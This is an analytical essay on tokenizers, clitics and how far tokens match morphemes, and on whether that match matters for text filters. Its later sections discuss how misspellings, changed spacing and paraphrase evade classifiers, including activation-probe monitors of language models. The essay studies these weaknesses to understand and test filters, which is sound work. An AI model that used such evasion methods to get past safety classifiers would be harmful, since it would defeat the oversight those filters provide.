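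Some newer tokenizers relax the rule that a token must stay within one word. Schmidt and colleagues describe two methods that first learn ordinary tokens and then merge whole words that often occur together, producing entries such as "of the". *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes a tokenizer with a second training stage that allows one chunk to include several words and the spaces between them. A token in such a vocabulary can be smaller than a morpheme or larger than an orthographic word.

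### Contractions

The seven endings at the start of GPT-2's pattern are "'s", "'t", "'re", "'ve", "'m", "'ll" and "'d". All except "'t" are clitics, and the rule splits those where linguists would. "Muffin's" becomes muffin·'s, "could've" becomes could·'ve, and "I'd've" becomes I·'d·'ve. "Muffins" has no apostrophe, so the rule leaves it whole, and the learned merges determine whether it is split. The pattern thus separates clitics by rule, while frequency determines whether affixes are split off. This is close to Zwicky and Pullum's distinction, although it depends entirely on where English writers put apostrophes.

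The exception is "n't". In "isn't", the run-of-letters alternative matches as many letters as it can, so it takes "isn" and stops at the apostrophe. The "'t" alternative then matches the rest, giving isn·'t. Linguists divide the word as is·n't, whether or not they regard "n't" as an affix. Because merges can't cross the boundary, GPT-2's training could never have produced a token "n't", although it is one of the most common negatives in English. "Won't" becomes won·'t, so the model receives the same unit for "won" in "we won't" and "we won".

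A pattern could easily make the same split as the linguists, so GPT-2's rule is a simplification that someone chose. The tokenizer for the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically analysed English text, splits "isn't" into is·n't. Gow-Smith mentions it as an example of the older kind of tokenizer, which relied only on written rules.

The rule also misses some contractions and finds others that aren't there. It lists the endings only in lower case, an oversight acknowledged in a comment in the code that Cerebras adapted, so "ISN'T" becomes ISN·'·T. It also lists only the straight apostrophe, so contractions with the curly one that many phones and word processors insert are split into three chunks too. If a message begins with the word "muffin" in single quotation marks, the program mistakes the first two characters for the ending of "I'm" and produces 'm·uffin·'. This doesn't happen in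 the middle of a sentence, because the quotation mark forms a chunk with the space before it.

The later GPT-4 pattern has the same seven endings but ignores case. GPT-4o's pattern keeps any such ending in the same chunk as the word, so the learned merges determine how "can't" is split, if at all. This makes a token "n't" possible, but in practice the merges often still leave a break at the apostrophe. Altıntaş and colleagues found that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "Google's" into Google·'s. BLOOM has no rule for contractions, so its splits also depend on the merges.

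The tokenizer of mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, goes furthest in separating clitics. It treats every punctuation mark as a boundary that no merge can cross, so it splits "he'll" into at least he·'·ll and "muffin's" into at least muffin·'·s, leaving the possessive as a bare "s".

These rules still give English special treatment. The pattern in *Motif 3*, from August 2026, has the same seven English endings. Other languages use apostrophes differently, and a few researchers have written rules for them. Meister (*TokEval*, 2026) made variants for elided articles, as in the French and Catalan *l'arbre* ("the tree"), and for Maltese words that end in an apostrophe, such as *ta'* ("of").

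### Italian and Turkish under ten tokenizers

The Italian for "the intent" is *l'intento*. The article loses its vowel before another vowel, and the apostrophe marks the loss. By Haspelmath's definition the article is a clitic, like English "the". The division that matches the grammar is l'·intento.

The Turkish word *saatteki* means "that is in the hour". It consists of *saat* ("hour"), *-te* ("in") and *-ki*, which makes the phrase describe a noun. The suffix for "in" is *-de* after most sounds but *-te* after a "t", so *saatdeki* is an easy spelling mistake to make.

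Altıntaş and colleagues recorded how ten tokenizers divide these words. Most are named after the models that use them. Tekken belongs to the French company Mistral, and TokenMonster is an independent design that converts the words to lower case.

| Tokenizer | L'intento | saatteki (correct) | saatdeki (misspelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | L'·int·ento | sa·atte·ki | saat·de·ki |
| Gemma-2 | L·'·int·ento | sa·atte·ki | saat·de·ki |
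| Llama-3.2 | L·'int·ento | sa·atte·ki | sa·at·deki |
| Qwen-3 | L·'int·ento | sa·atte·ki | sa·at·de·ki |
| Tekken | L·'int·ento | sa·atte·ki | sa·at·deki |
| GPT-4o | L·'int·ento | s·aat·te·ki | s·aat·de·ki |
| GPT-2 | L·'·intent·o | sa·at·te·ki | sa·at·d·eki |
| XGLM | L·'·inten·to | saat·teki | saat·deki |
| mBERT | L·'·intento | saat·tek·i | saat·deki |
| TokenMonster | l'·intent·o | sa·at·tek·i | sa·a·td·ek·i |

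None of the ten tokenizers divides l'intento correctly, as l'·intento. BLOOM and TokenMonster keep the apostrophe with the article but split the noun. mBERT keeps the noun whole but separates the apostrophe from the article. Four others attach the apostrophe to the noun, making its first piece 'int.

A small change in the pre-tokenization rules explains those four. A program on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows the GPT-2 and GPT-4 patterns side by side. In the GPT-2 pattern, only a space can join the letters after it. The GPT-4 pattern also allows this for any other single character that is not a letter, a digit or a line break, including an apostrophe, unless it begins one of the seven English endings. "L'intento" therefore becomes the chunks L·'intento, with the clitic's apostrophe attached to its host, and the merges then break up the second chunk.

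The Turkish results are stranger because BLOOM and Gemma-2 split the misspelling into exactly the right morphemes, saat·de·ki, but not the correct spelling. They split the correct spelling into sa·atte·ki, where the middle token combines the end of the noun with the suffix for "in". This is probably because "atte" is a common string in many languages and so has its own token, whereas "atde" is rare, so no merge crosses the boundary between noun and suffix.

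Five of the ten tokenizers (BLOOM, Gemma-2, Llama-3.2, Qwen-3 and Tekken) split the noun from its suffixes only when the word is misspelled. Four split them in both spellings. TokenMonster splits them only in the correct spelling, because it makes "td" a single token in the misspelled one.

The Turkish example is only one pair of words, and other errors have the expected effect. "Doctor" is normally a single token, but GPT-4o splits the typo "doctro" into doct·ro and Llama-3.2 splits it into do·ct·ro. Still, the Turkish example rules out any general claim that misspelling a word makes its tokens match morphemes less well. Changing letters can move token boundaries towards the morphemes or away from them, and one has to run the tokenizer to find out which.

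### Canonical and non-canonical tokenization

So far each tokenizer has given one division of each word, but its vocabulary usually allows others. To define them, let Σ be the set of characters and V the vocabulary. Σ\* is the set of all strings of characters, and V\* is the set of all sequences of tokens. A tokenizer then consists of two functions:

- an encoding function τ: Σ\* → V\*, which turns a string into tokens; and
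- a decoding function κ: V\* → Σ\*, which turns tokens back into a string.

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) calls an encoder τ and decoder κ exact if encoding any string s and then decoding it returns the original, so that κ(τ(s)) = s.

The set of valid tokenizations of s contains every sequence of tokens that decodes to it:

T(s) = {v ∈ V\* : κ(v) = s}.

The *canonical* tokenization, τ(s), is the one the tokenizer produces. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines every other member of T(s) as *non-canonical*.

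A vocabulary can include the right morphemes for a word without the tokenizer ever using them to divide it. In the toy sample, two more merges after those in the table add "cat" and "hat" to the vocabulary. "Cats" then has five valid tokenizations: cats, cat·s, c·ats, c·at·s and c·a·t·s. The first is canonical. The tokenizer never produces the linguist's division, cat·s, even though the vocabulary has both tokens, because its merges always lead to the whole word.

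A string of n characters has n − 1 places where a token boundary could fall, so it has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations. Real vocabularies allow fewer, since most strings are not tokens, but *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number still grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Text that someone types always receives its canonical tokenization. Non-canonical sequences arise when someone feeds tokens to a model directly. They also arise when a language model generates text, because it picks one token at a time and the resulting sequence may differ from the one τ would have given. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) points out that a model's output is therefore a mixture of canonical and non-canonical sequences. When a separate filter checks that output, a program first decodes it to text and encodes it again, so the filter receives the canonical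 tokenization.

A misspelling changes a word's tokens by changing the string, whereas a non-canonical tokenization encodes the same string with different tokens. The misspelling "mufin" has its own canonical tokenization, and it shares no tokenizations with "muffin" because each sequence of tokens decodes to only one string.

The set T(s) also makes precise the earlier test for whether a classifier depends on token boundaries. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) defines tokenization invariance as the property that f(t₁) = f(t₂) for a model f and any two tokenizations t₁ and t₂ of the same string. A classifier with this property would give "muffins" the same score however it was divided. It might still pass "mufin", because that is a different string.

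### What a bad cut loses

If a tokenizer is exact, a bad cut loses no text. The tokens sa·atte·ki still contain all eight letters of *saatteki* in order, and a programmer who wanted the morphemes could decode the tokens and analyse the string. But the cut hides the word's structure from the model, which receives three numbers, none of which stands for *saat* ("hour"). The model can connect them with *saat* only if it learned the connection in training.

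Not every tokenizer is exact. Meister's test suite measures the proportion of texts that come back unchanged after encoding and decoding, and the number of characters that must be edited to restore the rest. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (2024) defines a looser standard, consistency. A tokenizer is consistent with respect to a distribution of texts p if encoding and decoding leave p unchanged (κτp = p). A tokenizer that could not represent "ğ" might be consistent for English but not for Turkish.

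Tokenizers lose text in two main ways. Some replace anything their vocabulary can't spell with a single marker, the *unknown token*, while others, such as TokenMonster, ignore characters they don't know. mBERT's tokenizer replaces the whole Turkish word *ineğin* ("the cow's") with the unknown token, losing both the root and the suffix, but it splits the misspelling *inekin* into in·ekin and keeps every letter. The tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, can't represent curly brackets, which makes it a poor choice for computer code. Tokenizers that can fall back on single bytes, including most of those Altıntaş and colleagues examined, avoid the problem.

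The other is *lossy normalization*, in which the tokenizer replaces some characters with standard ones before it divides the text, so decoding can't recover the originals. XGLM's tokenizer turns a superscript "²" into an ordinary "2". mBERT's reduces tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces to a single space, and it removes or replaces zero-width characters.

Normalization can help a filter. If somebody puts an invisible character in the middle of "muffin" and the filter's tokenizer deletes that character, the classifier receives the plain word. But if the tokenizer replaces a word with the unknown token, the classifier can't distinguish it from any other word the tokenizer fails to represent, while a model whose tokenizer falls back on bytes still receives every letter.

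## How far tokens match morphemes, and whether the match matters

Researchers have measured how well tokens match morphemes in dozens of languages, and found the match fairly good in English and poor in most others. They disagree about whether models work better when the two match. The Turkish pair *saatteki* and *saatdeki* is too small a sample to show how common matches are or whether they help.

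*Morphological alignment* is the degree to which token boundaries fall on morpheme boundaries. To measure it, researchers need a gold segmentation, which is a list of words already divided into morphemes. The list usually comes from a dictionary or from text that linguists have annotated.

### Precision, recall and MorphScore

Let G be the set of morpheme boundaries inside a word and T the set of token boundaries. Then

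precision = |G ∩ T| / |T| and recall = |G ∩ T| / |G|.

Precision is the share of the tokenizer's cuts that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct cuts that it makes. Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, give the example of "books" divided into boo·k·s. Only one of the two cuts, the one before "s", is correct, so precision is 1/2. That cut falls at the word's only morpheme boundary, so recall is 1. F1, a common way to combine the two, equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 2/3.

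In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) introduced a simpler measure, MorphScore, for 22 languages. It uses one morpheme boundary per word, usually the one between the stem and what follows. A word scores 1 if the tokenizer cuts there and 0 if it doesn't, whatever other cuts it makes. A language's MorphScore is the average of these scores, excluding words that the tokenizer leaves whole.

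The table applies these measures to four words. "Gathered" and *arabaları* ("the cars", as the object of a verb) come from *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025).

| Morphemes | Tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 | MorphScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book·s | boo·k·s | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| gather·ed | gathere·d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
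| gather·ed | g·a·t·h·e·r·e·d | 1/7 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| saat·te·ki | sa·atte·ki | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| araba·lar·ı | araba·ları | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| araba·lar·ı | arabalar·ı | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |

A tokenizer that splits "gathered" into single letters gets a perfect score from MorphScore, because one of its seven cuts must be correct. The two divisions of *arabaları* each make one of the two correct cuts and no wrong ones, yet MorphScore gives them opposite results. The 70-language version of MorphScore, from 2025, reports precision and recall instead, and precision penalises the extra cuts in "gathered".

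*Evaluating Subword Tokenization* (Batsuren, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) describes the UniMorph Labeller, a program that sorts tokenizations into categories instead of scoring them. It covers over half a million English words. If the whole word is a token, the label is "vocab". If the word is split into n tokens, the program looks up the ways of dividing it into n morphemes and counts how many tokens match. If at least n − 1 match, the tokenization is "morphological", and if fewer do, it is "alien". For example, clerk·ing is morphological and cler·king is alien. One mismatch is allowed because spelling can change when morphemes combine, so swap·pi·ness is morphological even though the middle morpheme of "swappiness" is "-y". When the researchers checked the labels by hand, 98% were right.

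### Fertility

*Fertility* is the mean number of tokens per word. Developers usually want it low, since a model needs more computing power to process a longer sequence. Fertility measures how many cuts a tokenizer makes, while alignment measures whether those cuts fall at morpheme boundaries, so a tokenizer can do well on one and badly on the other. A tokenizer that left every word whole would have a fertility of 1 but find no morpheme boundaries within words. ByT5, which splits text into single bytes, cuts at every morpheme boundary in English but uses 4.4 tokens per word.

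Less extreme tokenizers show the same trade-off. *Morpheus* (2026) describes a Turkish tokenizer designed around morphemes. On a Turkish test, 57.1% of the distinct tokens it used were real morphemes or words, compared with 32–33% for ordinary subword tokenizers. But it used 1.90 tokens per word, while the ordinary ones used 1.48 to 1.56.

A tokenizer's fertility can also be about right while its cuts are wrong. In *Contextual morphologically-guided tokenization for Latin encoder models*, Hudspeth, Burns and O’Connor (2026) compared several tokenizers with a gold segmentation that averaged 1.94 morphemes per word. An ordinary Unigram tokenizer averaged 1.87 tokens per word but divided only 10.8% of the words exactly as the gold segmentation did. A WordPiece tokenizer aided by a Latin dictionary matched 84.3% of them, although its fertility of 2.18 was further from the gold average.

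### Scores for widely used tokenizers

For their 70-language test, Arnett and colleagues derived the morphemes from annotated text that lists each word with its dictionary form. "Launched" has the dictionary form "launch", so it divides into launch·ed. They dropped irregular forms, for which this method gives nonsense. Here are some of their results for three tokenizers, with precision first and recall second.

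| Language | XGLM | Gemma 3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.81, 0.91 | 0.72, 0.75 | 0.58, 0.64 |
| German | 0.63, 0.77 | 0.15, 0.23 | 0.07, 0.16 |
| Spanish | 0.63, 0.77 | 0.15, 0.19 | 0.10, 0.14 |
| Turkish | 0.38, 0.65 | 0.20, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.48 |
| Georgian | 0.23, 0.42 | 0.06, 0.21 | 0.06, 0.98 |

English does best under all three. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 put most of their cuts in the wrong place even in German and Spanish, which have plenty of text for a tokenizer to learn from. Llama 3 cuts Georgian words nearly everywhere, so it finds nearly every boundary (recall 0.98), but few of its cuts are correct (precision 0.06).

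The test words are mostly inflected forms like "launched", so the scores describe affixes much better than clitics.

### Studies that found no benefit

Arnett and Bergen investigated why language models do worse in agglutinative languages than in fusional ones. An agglutinative language, such as Turkish, tends to use a separate morpheme for each grammatical meaning, so its words can be long. A fusional language combines several meanings in one ending, as Spanish does with the "-o" of *hablo* ("I speak"), which marks person, number and tense. Arnett and Bergen confirmed the gap by comparing the perplexity of 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. Perplexity is lower when a model is better at predicting text it has not seen.

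By MorphScore, tokenizers cut agglutinative words in better places than fusional ones, with averages of 66.3% and 53.3%. This contradicts one possible explanation, that they cut agglutinative words in worse places. MorphScore also had no significant correlation with perplexity (p = 0.580), but that test was weak. Its reported statistics imply that it used only 15 languages, and with so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.5 to be significant. The test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from aligning tokens with morphemes.

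Their preferred explanation was the amount of data. The same content can take up to about five times as many bytes in some languages as in English, so training sets of equal size can hold different amounts of information. In models trained on data adjusted for this, agglutinative languages still had higher perplexity (143.6 against 132.6), but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077).

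Poelman and colleagues object to several steps in this argument. Perplexity is averaged over tokens, so it is hard to compare between models with different tokenizers and test texts. The averages for the two groups also obscure a lot of variation. English, which is fusional, had the second-highest MorphScore of all, and five fusional languages scored higher than Turkish. The single boundary MorphScore checks may not be the most important one. In words of three or more morphemes, the tokenizers they tested usually missed the boundaries between suffixes more often than the one after the stem. In Hungarian, for instance, recall was 71% after the stem and 44% between suffixes. A wrong cut between suffixes can also do more damage, because suffixes are short and may lose half their letters.

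In the broader 70-language study, Arnett and colleagues compared alignment with published scores for five families of models (BLOOM, XGLM, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) on seven tasks, including commonsense reasoning, topic classification and subject-verb agreement. Models did slightly worse where alignment was better, but the correlation was tiny. Alignment accounted for 2.4% of the variation in scores when measured by recall (a correlation of about −0.15) and 0.5% when measured by precision (about −0.07). The correlation stayed slightly negative whether or not the researchers counted single-token words or gave common words more weight.

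I would not conclude from the minus sign that alignment does harm.

 

Llama 2's tokenizer has perfect recall in Georgian, Tamil and Malayalam because it splits their words into characters or bytes. Llama 2 also had little training in these languages. Such cases alone could produce a negative correlation with recall, and the researchers say their results are not conclusive.

Evidence on prediction supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Unigram tokenizers match morphemes better than BPE in English and Japanese, according to earlier work that Poelman and colleagues cite. Yet in the controlled comparisons in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), switching to Unigram consistently made models worse at predicting text.

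### Evidence that alignment helps

The Latin study reached a more favourable result, although two of its three authors, Hudspeth and O'Connor, had also worked on the 70-language study. Hudspeth and colleagues trained eight models of 110 million parameters on the same 195 million words of Latin, changing only the tokenizer. In the most thorough version, the program Lemlat divided each word into morphemes before the tokenizer's training began, and the tokenizer could not merge across those divisions. When a word could be divided in several ways, its part of speech in the sentence usually determined which division was used.

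They tested the models on four tasks: labelling the grammatical form of each word, finding names, choosing between the senses of an ambiguous word, and judging whether two texts had the same author. The table shows the scores out of 100, first for the ordinary tokenizer and then for the version with morphemes.

| Task | Unigram | WordPiece |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical form | 89.5 → 91.0 | 89.9 → 91.2 |
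| Names | 65.9 → 73.1 | 66.2 → 72.7 |
| Word senses | 61.8 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 59.8 |
| Authorship | 61.3 → 67.3 | 65.4 → 64.6 |

The gains on the first two tasks were statistically significant, and they were larger on kinds of text that the tasks' training examples did not cover. On such text, the best Unigram version raised the score for names from 32.2 to 45.4, and the score for grammatical form rose from 77.7 to 82.1. On the other two tasks, some scores rose and others fell. The researchers trained only one model per tokenizer, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

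Batsuren and colleagues also found a benefit in English. They tested four kinds of model on words that did not appear in the tasks' training examples. One task was to decide whether a definition fits a word, such as "the activity of recording business transactions" for "clerking". All four did worse on words with alien tokenizations than on words with morphological ones. But a tokenizer gives each word only one canonical tokenization, so the comparison is between different words, and those with alien tokenizations may be harder for other reasons.

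### Why the results differ

Part of the answer may be the amount of data. A model trained on thousands of examples of a word form can learn what its tokens mean together, even if the word is split oddly. Matching morphemes should help most with forms that are rare or absent in the training data, and the Latin gains on unfamiliar kinds of text fit this. Model size varies along with data. The 70-language study used models with up to 70 billion parameters, over 600 times as many as the Latin ones, so small models with little data could benefit even if large ones show no visible benefit. No study here changed size and data separately while holding the tokenizers fixed, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

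In Latin, how much the match helps clearly depends on the task. Word endings carry much of the grammar, so a model can label grammatical form more easily when the ending is a separate token. To tell two senses of a word apart, the model needs the root and the context, and Hudspeth and colleagues suggest that separate tokens for endings may just add noise.

*Disputed gold segmentations* are another source of disagreement. The WordPiece tokenizer matched 84.3% of one Latin gold segmentation but only 8.3% of another. The first came from Lemlat, which had also guided the tokenizer, so a high score was expected. The two lists also contain different words, which explains some of the gap. Even with a good dictionary, the correct segmentation of a word can depend on the sentence it appears in, which a word list doesn't include. Lemlat divides *adversari* as adversar·i if it is an adjective and advers·ari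 if it is an infinitive.

Besides matching morphemes more closely, a morphological tokenizer tends to cut words more finely than BPE and to cut a given word more consistently. Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, separated some of these effects in Amharic, where related words share a root made of consonants. They built one tokenizer with a token for each real root and a scrambled one that made the same number of cuts but assigned root tokens to words at random. At finding names, the real-root tokenizer beat BPE by 9.1 points and the scrambled one beat it by 4.3, so only the other 4.9 points came from getting the roots right.

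They then repeated the experiment with new code and a different source of roots. Real roots again beat scrambled ones, by 4.7 points, but this time the harm from finer cutting outweighed the benefit of correct roots, so the morphological tokenizer did worse than BPE. Two teams that compared only the morphological tokenizer with BPE could have published opposite conclusions about morphology, even though correct roots helped by nearly the same amount in both experiments.

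A similar experiment in Tagalog had a different result. Tagalog puts some affixes inside the root, so *sumulat* ("wrote") is *sulat* ("write") with *-um-* inserted. Antall and Saha (2026), in *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?*, built a tokenizer that takes out the affix and restores the root. A scrambled version took out the wrong letters, for example leaving *slat*, but always divided a given word the same way. In translation, the correct version beat BPE by 1.49 points at one level of fertility, and the scrambled version beat it by 1.54. At a second level, the correct version scored higher than the scrambled one, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. The benefit may therefore come from dividing words consistently, whether or not the divisions are right. Wrong divisions did some harm in finding names, but only at one of the two levels.

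The models in both experiments had only one or two million parameters, which limits what we can infer from them about large models. In the Amharic experiment, changing how the model combined a word's tokens to label it moved scores by up to 13.4 points, but the same change moved scores by less than one point in two larger, pretrained models.

### What follows for filters

These results are only indirect evidence about filters, because the tasks measure performance on ordinary text. An evader can choose a form that was absent from a subword classifier's training data, and a correlation near zero across ordinary tasks doesn't rule out that alignment makes a large difference on such forms. The Latin gains also don't show that better alignment would help against misspellings such as "mufin", because those gains came from words that a dictionary could recognise.

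The nearest parallel is an unfamiliar but correctly formed word. Suppose a classifier's training examples include "muffin" but not "muffinless". If its tokenizer produces muffin·less, the classifier can use what it learned about "muffin". The Latin and English results give some reason to expect it to do better with this split than with muff·inless. This would reduce misses and might stop an evader who relies on rare endings. But a filter usually judges a whole passage, and on the two Latin tasks least concerned with individual word forms, morphemes helped in some cases and hurt in others.

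The Amharic experiment also suggests a control for testing this directly. If a filter with a morphological tokenizer proves harder to evade than one with BPE, the reason could be that it splits words into more pieces. To attribute the difference to morphemes, the experimenter would also need a filter whose tokenizer makes as many splits, but in places other than morpheme boundaries.

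## The argument from clitics to filters, premise by premise

The idea that clitics reveal a weakness in filters combines several claims, and some have much better support than others. Written out as an argument, it has six premises and two conclusions:

1. No simple rule picks out the words of a language.
2. Word splitters and tokenizers apply a fixed rule all the same.
3. Some filters base their verdicts on the units that such a rule produces.
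4. A writer can change a text so that its units change but its meaning stays the same.
5. After some of these changes, the reader still recovers the meaning but the filter no longer flags the text.

Therefore, a writer can evade such a filter.

6. Morphemes stay the same under these changes.

Therefore, a morpheme-aware filter would resist evasion.

The first conclusion follows almost directly from premise 5, because the changes described there are evasions if a writer makes them on purpose. Premises 1 to 4 are meant to explain why these evasions work, which is that filters divide text by a rule that can't be right everywhere. Someone could accept premise 5 and reject this explanation, for example by holding that filters fail because they are small and have seen few misspellings. Better tokens should help if the first explanation is right, and more training should help if the second is.

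### The premises about units

Premise 1 is well supported if it means that no single criterion works in every language, as Haspelmath argued. But a filter for English only needs a rule that works in English, and a rule that combines several criteria would be enough.

Premise 2 holds for most software. The Unicode Consortium, for instance, publishes guidelines for default boundaries between words. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes one exception, a classifier for toxic comments that reads bytes and has no fixed division into larger units. At each position, it scores blocks of one to four bytes and blends the blocks in proportion to their scores. Training adjusts the scoring, so the classifier learns which groupings are useful.

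A fixed splitting rule can be wrong by a linguist's standards without helping an evader, because a classifier can learn common forms such as isn·'t despite the odd split. An evader needs a form whose units the filter has not learned to interpret, whether or not those units match morphemes.

Premise 3 is true of whole-word lists, but a classifier's score may barely change when token boundaries move.

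The cleanest evidence for premise 4 comes from changing the tokens while leaving the characters alone. *Broken Tokens?* tested three language models on 20 benchmarks, replacing the canonical tokens with a random, finer division of the same text. On average, Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo-2 kept 73.1%. With the text divided into single characters, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. The models could still mostly recover the meaning, and those that scored highest on ordinary text did so best.

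The same result weakens the explanation in premises 1 to 4. If a filter were a model like Qwen-2.5, moving the token boundaries in its input would often make little difference to its verdict. An ordinary writer's evasions also change the characters in the text, which may matter more than where the boundaries fall.

### Whether morphemes stay the same

Premise 6 is true of some changes and false of others, as the forms of "muffin" illustrate.

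| Kind of change | Example | The morpheme "muffin" in the new text |
|---|---|---|
| Add an affix | muffins | Present |
| Add a clitic | muffin's | Present |
| Remove a space | amuffin | Present, but joined to its neighbour |
| Insert a space | muf fin | Interrupted |
| Misspell | mufin | Misspelled |
| Paraphrase | small cake in a paper case | Absent |

A defender of premise 6 could reply that "mufin" still contains the morpheme "muffin" because a reader understands it that way. The morpheme survives in that sense, but only because the reader supplies the missing letter. A filter would have to do the same before looking up the morpheme, and according to premise 5, filters sometimes can't. So premise 6 is either false of misspellings or true in a sense that gives a morpheme-aware filter no advantage. Premise 6 is false of the paraphrase in both senses, since the reader gets the same meaning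 from entirely different morphemes.

### The analogy with clitics

For a whole-word list that misses "muffin's", the connection with clitics is literal: the clitic is what defeats the match. Extending the point to subword classifiers and deliberate respellings requires an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the general form. Two domains, a source and a target, are alike in some known respects, the source has a further feature, and so the target plausibly has it too. The philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns:

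| | Source: linguists and clitics | Target: filters and respellings |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Spaces are a poor guide to words | Spaces are a poor guide to what a filter should check |
| Known similarity | Writers attach "'s" to its neighbour | Evaders can join or split neighbouring strings |
| Known similarity | Every single criterion has exceptions | Every fixed rule divides some expressions oddly |
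| Inferred similarity | Clitics defeat simple definitions | Respellings defeat filters |

Hesse called the relations across a row horizontal and those within a column vertical. Her first requirement was that the horizontal relations include observable similarities, and here they do. But similarities give little support to a conclusion unless they are relevant to it. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody would infer from this that congruent line segments do too.

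Hesse's second requirement was that the vertical relations be causal, and the argument from clitics does not meet it. Clitics are counterexamples to simple definitions of a word because tests for wordhood that usually agree give different results for them. That relation is logical. A respelling evades a classifier by causing its score to fall, and the disagreement among linguists' tests gives us no reason to expect that effect.

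The requirement may be too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve properties with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Paul Bartha, another philosopher, asks only for a clear connection in the source, such as a cause or a mathematical proof, and some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. Clitics have a clear connection with the failure of definitions, because two analyses of one form give different results. A filter that applies a single rule gives only one result, but that result can differ from a reader's interpretation. This part of the analogy carries over, and it leads to premise 5, not to a conclusion about morphemes.

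Both philosophers also hold that an analogy fails if the domains differ in a respect critical to the inference. Clitics follow grammatical rules and are frequent in training text, so a classifier has many chances to learn that "muffin's" concerns muffins. Deliberate respellings do not have to be regular or frequent, and an evader can choose one because it is rare.

Linguistic analyses and tokenizers are also judged by different standards. Linguists dispute whether "n't" is an affix or a clitic, and one side may be mistaken. A tokenizer only has to divide a string reversibly, so the split isn·'t is not an error. The formal definition in *The Foundations of Tokenization* requires no particular relation between characters and tokens, let alone between tokens and morphemes.

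The encyclopedia's objection to Hesse's version of this condition is that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. Here, the differences are compatible with the modest claim that linguists and programmers both rely on conventional boundaries, but they undermine the claim that respellings defeat classifiers for the same reason that clitics defeat definitions.

John Norton, who doubts that analogies follow any general rules, holds that each one depends on a fact that covers both domains, together with further facts about the target. The best candidate for that shared fact here is that any fixed way of dividing text will sometimes differ from the way people understand it. To conclude that text can evade a filter, we would also need to know that the filter depends on the division and that the reader understands the text regardless. But these are premises 3 and 5, which the analogy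 was supposed to make more plausible.

The comparison with clitics can still suggest what to investigate. In a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Kenny Easwaran observes that people typically argue by analogy in areas they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. Filters are easier to experiment on than many of the subjects he has in mind, so direct tests should replace the analogy wherever they are available.

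### Two thought experiments

Suppose that the baking forum's filter and the reader it protects are copies of one language model, with the same training, the same context and the same time to compute. Their tokenizer divides "muffin" into mu·ffin and "muffins" into muff·ins, so neither copy ever receives a token for the noun. Nobody can evade this filter, even though its tokens match morphemes very poorly.

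The reason is simple. Let V be the policy that assigns a verdict to each meaning. Since the filter recovers whatever the reader recovers, its verdict is F(s) = V(M(s)). If a change preserves the meaning for the reader, then M(s) = M(s′), and

F(s) = V(M(s)) = V(M(s′)) = F(s′).

The filter's verdict can't change while the message stays readable, because a respelling that confuses the filter also confuses the reader. This argument holds for any tokenizer, so a mismatch between tokens and morphemes is not *sufficient* for evasion.

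The closest real filters are activation probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes them as monitors that use a language model's internal states, so they need no second model to process the text. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compute a score from values the protected model has already calculated for each token. Such a probe uses exactly the same tokens as the protected model but is less capable, because a simple formula applied to intermediate values may miss something that the model works out later.

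For the second thought experiment, suppose the filter is a small classifier that reads bytes, so none of its tokens crosses a morpheme boundary. Its training data never included the spelling "mufin". A forum member writes "I ate a mufin", the filter passes the message, and everyone on the forum understands it.

A mismatch between tokens and morphemes is not necessary for evasion either. Bytes arguably match morphemes badly too, since most of the cuts fall inside a morpheme, so we can instead give the filter a perfect morphological tokenizer. The member now writes "I ate one of those small cakes in a paper case". The tokenizer finds every morpheme, but the message still evades the filter, which has never learned that the phrase can refer to a muffin, while the other members have.

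Lees and colleagues tested something close to the byte-level case. They replaced between 0 and 50% of the letters in English comments with substitutes that they judged people could still read. Every classifier became less accurate as the percentage rose, but the byte-level one beat the subword classifiers at every level above zero. They then trained two of the models on comments with 30% of the letters replaced. The byte-level model recovered fully, to 86.0 on a scale where 100 means ranking every toxic comment above every acceptable one. A subword model, mT5-small, reached 84.5, 2.1 points below its result on unaltered text.

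Even the byte-level filter lost accuracy, which supports the second thought experiment, and its recovery suggests that it had mainly lacked training on altered text. Its smaller losses suggest that the units a filter reads also matter somewhat, though the models differed in design and training as well as in their tokens. The substitutions were also random, whereas an evader would choose them. The classifier was built for a service that Jigsaw, a Google unit, will close on December 31, 2026, according to the service's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

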